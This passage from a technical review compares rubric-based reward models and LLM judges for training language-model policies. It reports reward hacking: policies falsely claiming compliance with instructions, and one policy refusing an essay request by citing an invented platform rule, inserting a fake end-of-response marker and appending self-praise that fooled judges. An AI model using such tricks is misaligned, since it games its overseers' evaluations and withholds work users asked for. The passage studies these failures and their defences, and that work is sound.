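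DPO with the same scorer did not cause this damage, and the strict IFEval score rose to 73.9. The DPO pairs came from the starting policy, which almost never claimed compliance, so training had few such claims to reinforce. GRPO samples from the policy as it changes, so it can reinforce a habit as soon as it appears.

### The same reward with a different result

Xu and colleagues had already used Rubric-ARM to train the same policy with GRPO, and strict IFEval went up from 72.5 to 76.2. The published settings differ in several ways:

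| Setting | Xu and colleagues | Liu and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| Weight of the drift penalty | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 6 | 6 |
| Batch size | 288 | 240 |

Liu and Wang doubled the learning rate and cut the drift penalty to a tenth, so their policy could move further from its starting point and had more opportunity to find a trick. The mix of prompts could also matter, since most of their 21,627 prompts came from an instruction-following dataset. They trained each policy only once, so the result could also be due to chance.

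The settings cannot be the whole explanation, since the same ones produced just one explicit claim of compliance when Rubric-RM was the reward and at most two when ReVeR was. Joint training is another possible cause, because Rubric-RM's parts were trained separately, but a single run with each scorer is too little evidence to establish it. Rubric-RM's policy also had some of the same trouble, failing 34% of the capitalisation requirements. Running Rubric-ARM again under both sets of settings, with several random seeds, would help to separate these causes.

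The policy that Xu and colleagues trained in the earlier run gained 22.7 points on AlpacaEval but only 8.6 with length control, which suggests that much of its apparent improvement also came from longer answers.

Nobody has tested RUBRIC-ARROW this way. Its policy reached 76.2 on strict IFEval in Jiang and colleagues' own GRPO run, but this offers little reassurance because Rubric-ARM's policy reached the same score with the same learning rate and drift penalty, and Rubric-ARM still failed under the other settings. RUBRIC-ARROW's judge also relies on reading the response, so a response that confidently claims to comply could mislead it too.

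### Checks that a claim cannot change

ReVeR's judge can run a program on the response. Suppose a user sets a limit of 100 words, and the policy writes a 130-word response that claims to be within the limit. A judge that only reads the response may believe the claim. If the judge runs a word count, it finds 130 words, and the response fails the hard rule.

The protection covers only what a program can measure. For a criterion such as balance or depth, the judge still has to read the answer, and a sentence praising the answer's balance might raise its mark. Liu and Wang also did not train a policy against ReVeR with the interpreter switched off. Their results are consistent with executed checks preventing self-praise from raising the mark, but ReVeR's different training data and pointwise scoring may also have helped.

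### Judges that reason before scoring

Liu, Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled study of how the judge affects the policy. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open reasoning model, as the standard of quality and collected its scores from 0 to 9 for about 164,000 responses. They then trained smaller Qwen3 judges to predict these scores. Some judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, after learning to imitate the large model's reasoning and then training with GRPO. If the correct score is $s$ and the judge gives a valid score $\hat s$, its reward is

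$$R = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81},$$

so an error of three points still earns 0.89.

Each judge then supplied the reward for policies that trained for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. This makes ties rare in the same way as RUBRIC-ARROW's margins. Agreement in the table is Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

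| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | What gpt-oss-120b thought of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion, no reasoning | 87.8 | Better at first, then worse |
| 14 billion, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Better at first, then worse |
| 8 billion, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Never reached high scores |
| 4 billion, reasoning, imitation and GRPO | 85.9 | Very high scores by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning, imitation and GRPO | 89.3 | Very high scores by the end |

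Agreement on fixed responses predicted the outcome poorly. The two judges that scored about 86 led to opposite results, and the small reasoning judge did better than a non-reasoning judge more than three times its size. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. A drift penalty did not prevent it either, which suggests that the stronger penalty in Rubric-ARM's original run may not reliably prevent it.

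The rubrics in the second row came from gpt-oss-120b itself, so good criteria did not make up for a judge that scores without reasoning. RUBRIC-ARROW's judge writes an explanation for each criterion, so it falls between the two kinds. Longer reasoning also helped. Among eight-billion-parameter judges, those averaging 43 tokens of reasoning led to worse reward hacking than those averaging 200, and the best results came from a judge that averaged 982. RUBRIC-ARROW's judge has at most 1,024 tokens for an entire rubric.

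When the researchers read the highly rated responses, however, they found that the policy had learned to deceive the judges. In one case, a user asked for an essay on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented platform rule, then inserted a false end-of-response marker and added an assessment praising the refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 responses, and all of them used this strategy. Rewriting the instructions for gpt-oss-120b to warn against it did not help.

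The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had played no part in training. Under this judge, the eight-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The deception worked on gpt-oss-120b probably because the small judge had inherited the large model's blind spots along with its reasoning.

This weakens evidence from benchmarks judged by language models, including Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench. IFEval is safer because a program checks the responses. Under GRPO, RUBRIC-ARROW gained 3.4 points on IFEval, much less than it gained on AlpacaEval.

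Reasoning judges also take a lot of compute. The researchers used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

### The same rubrics with different judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and changed only the judge. They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with each of five judges, none of which they had trained. The resulting policies scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, compared with 0.257 before training. A judge that worked well for one subject did not always work well for another, as DeepSeek-V3.1 was nearly the best of the five for medicine (0.338) but the worst for science.

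GPT-4o-mini led to the highest score on HealthBench, but it also graded the benchmark. Regrading with a model from another developer produced similar rankings.

Training with some judges also led to very long answers. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of the policy's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters after training, up from 4% before. With GPT-4o-mini, 43% did, and a length penalty reduced this to 0.2% without lowering the policy's score.

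Combining two judges helped only with some care. When the researchers averaged the ratings from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, the policy scored 0.307, between the results for each judge alone. Their method, RaRE, makes two changes. It reads each judge's probabilities for the ratings 1 to 5 and computes their mean $E_j$ and variance $V_j$. The combined rating gives more weight to the more certain judge:

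$$r = \frac{c_1 E_1 + c_2 E_2}{c_1 + c_2}, \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{1 + V_j}.$$

RaRE also removes a response's influence on training if the two judges' mean ratings differ by more than a set limit, which was 1.2 points for medicine. Suppose one judge assigns equal probability to 2 and 4, and the other assigns all its probability to 5. Their means are 3 and 5, with weights of 0.5 and 1, so the combined rating is 4.33. Because the means differ by 2 points, RaRE replaces that rating with the average rating of the other responses in the group, which gives the response an advantage of zero.

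With DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini, weighting by certainty alone scored 0.330, slightly worse than either judge on its own. Adding the disagreement rule raised the score to 0.364. On science questions, RaRE scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Chance may also have affected the medical results considerably. In a smaller test, the researchers varied the disagreement limit for a simple average of two judges. Raising it from 1.2 to 1.4 points reduced the share of removed responses from 5% to 2%, but the score fell from 0.330 to 0.273. That drop is larger than the spread among the five judges, and so small a change in the data seems unlikely to explain all of it. The HealthBench confidence intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

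### When the policy outgrows the scorer

A frozen scorer gives the same response the same expected score at step 50 and step 500, but its mistakes matter more as the policy adapts to it.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured this effect by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with fixed rubrics and a frozen judge. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. The judge's mark counted as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

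With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly awarded credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. Using the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge slowed this problem but didn't remove it. The share of wrong new credits stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, and the HealthBench score was still improving at the end of training.

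In 36% of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. This matters for RUBRIC-ARROW because its length bonus encourages such merged criteria. In most of the remaining cases, the judge credited a point that the response only implied, or accepted a related but different point.

The rubrics were a weakness even with the stronger judge. Leading models preferred the trained policy when they graded with the rubrics, but preferred the starting policy when they judged without them. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A jointly trained generator has a similar limitation because it sees only the prompt, so it cannot add a criterion for a fault that appears partway through training. A developer could add one by hand, such as a rule against claims of compliance.

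A second judge can help show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes grading the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The warning signs are a rising share of criteria that only the training judge marks as met and a growing gap between the two judges' scores.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses $y$ with the rubric $R$ in its prompt, and the researchers then compare how probable those responses are with and without the rubric:

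$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, R)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. The difference is normally negative. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. In all four of their main runs, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of the point where the three outside models rated the policy highest. The training reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning.

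Updating the scorer during training lets it learn about new ways the policy exploits it, but this also changes the scoring standard. If the policy and judge share a reward, training can collapse as described earlier. New rubrics may also fail to remove old biases, such as a preference for longer responses. OnlineRubrics writes new criteria during training by comparing responses. According to figures cited by Jiang and colleagues, it raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's plain AlpacaEval score from 33.5 to 55.0 but lowered its length-controlled score from 36.2 to 30.4.

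A developer could also update the scorer in stages. Iterative DPO collects new responses from the improved policy in each round but keeps the same scorer. Because RUBRIC-ARROW's reinforcement learning needs only preference pairs, the developer could have people label some of those new responses, run another judge phase and generator phase, and freeze both models again. The standard would then stay fixed within each round. Each update would require new labels from people who check the responses carefully enough not to be misled by the same flaws that the scorer missed.
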